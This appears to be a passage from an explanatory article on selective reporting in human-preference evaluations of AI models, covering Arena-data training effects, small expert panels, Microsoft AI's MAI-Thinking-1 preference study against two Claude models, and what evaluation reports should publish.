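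To estimate how much this access helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of one model with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on a set of Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objected that an AI judge had picked the winners, so the result does not show how much the training would have raised the model's score with human voters. But it suggests that developers can train a model for this kind of prompt without improving it more generally.

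A small controlled panel is better when the question concerns particular people and tasks. A hospital choosing software to summarise patient records can't post those records on a public site, and the doctors who will use the summaries are the right people to judge them. The hospital can also keep both systems' settings fixed, give several doctors the same pair and check each summary for errors. But using a small panel doesn't prevent selective reporting. If someone tests ten variants and reports only the best, luck raises the winner's score far more with 100 judgments per variant than with thousands.

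### A developer's own study: MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model, includes a fairly large preference study. The company hired Surge AI, a data-labelling firm, whose screened raters compared the model with two of Anthropic's models on 1,276 tasks in English. Some tasks came from experts and others from filtered logs of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Raters first checked each answer for problems such as factual errors, then gave an overall preference on a seven-point scale.

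| Opponent | MAI-Thinking-1 won | Tied | Lost | Average preference, from −1.5 to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 6% | 45% | 0.07 ± 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 5% | 52% | −0.07 ± 0.06 |

If each task drew one independent judgment, the 95% interval for the 4-point lead over Sonnet would run from about −1 to 9 points, so the counts alone are consistent with no preference. The average preference, which also reflects how strongly raters felt, is about a seventh of one step on the scale, and its 95% interval narrowly excludes zero, if that is what the ± marks. The 9-point loss to Opus is much clearer in the counts.

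Raters found MAI-Thinking-1 more concise than Sonnet and better in style and tone, but about equal in factual accuracy, completeness and following instructions. This suggests its small lead came mainly from presentation.

The report gives both results, but the company's publicity was more selective. The passage on human preference in Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* says that "users" preferred the model to Sonnet 4.6, but gives no percentages and leaves out the loss to Opus. The raters were paid professionals, whom Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* product page calls "independent". Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1* page on its Azure site describes the result against Sonnet as parity, which fits the win and loss counts better.

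Surge says Microsoft ran the evaluation to measure people's preferences "and to publish it". Paying for a study gives the client control over the prompts, the opponents and which results to advertise, though it doesn't make blinded raters favour the client. In its account, Microsoft AI describes the agreement between raters as strong but gives no figure and doesn't state how many people judged each task. The account also omits the full set of prompts and the individual judgments, so readers can't repeat the analysis.

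### What a report should publish

Readers can detect selection only if they can see what the developer chose from.

| What to publish | What readers can check |
|---|---|
| All prompts, including dropped ones and the reasons | whether the remaining prompts favour one system |
| Every variant, baseline and criterion tested, with its result | whether the headline is the best of many |
| Each judgment, with codes for the prompt and rater and the position of each output | whether another tie rule or a correction for clustering changes the result |
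| All exclusions, and the result without them | whether the exclusions created the lead |
| Who paid, who chose the prompts and who could block publication | who had the opportunity and the motive to select |

If a study lists every variant it tested, readers can correct for the selection of the best one, just as they would for several criteria. With ten variants and 100 judgments each, the best variant needs about 64 wins to count as significantly better than the baseline, up from 60 for a single variant.

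Publishing every prompt and answer may expose personal information, and developers can train on the prompts once they are public. A one-off study can release its prompts after removing private details, because it won't use them again. A continuing leaderboard can release a sample of old votes and withhold recent ones.

Disclosure still depends on the developer's honesty, since readers can't correct for a variant that nobody mentions. A preregistered plan that names the variant and the baseline makes such omissions harder. Giving an outside group the raw data and the right to publish the result, whichever system wins, also helps prevent them.
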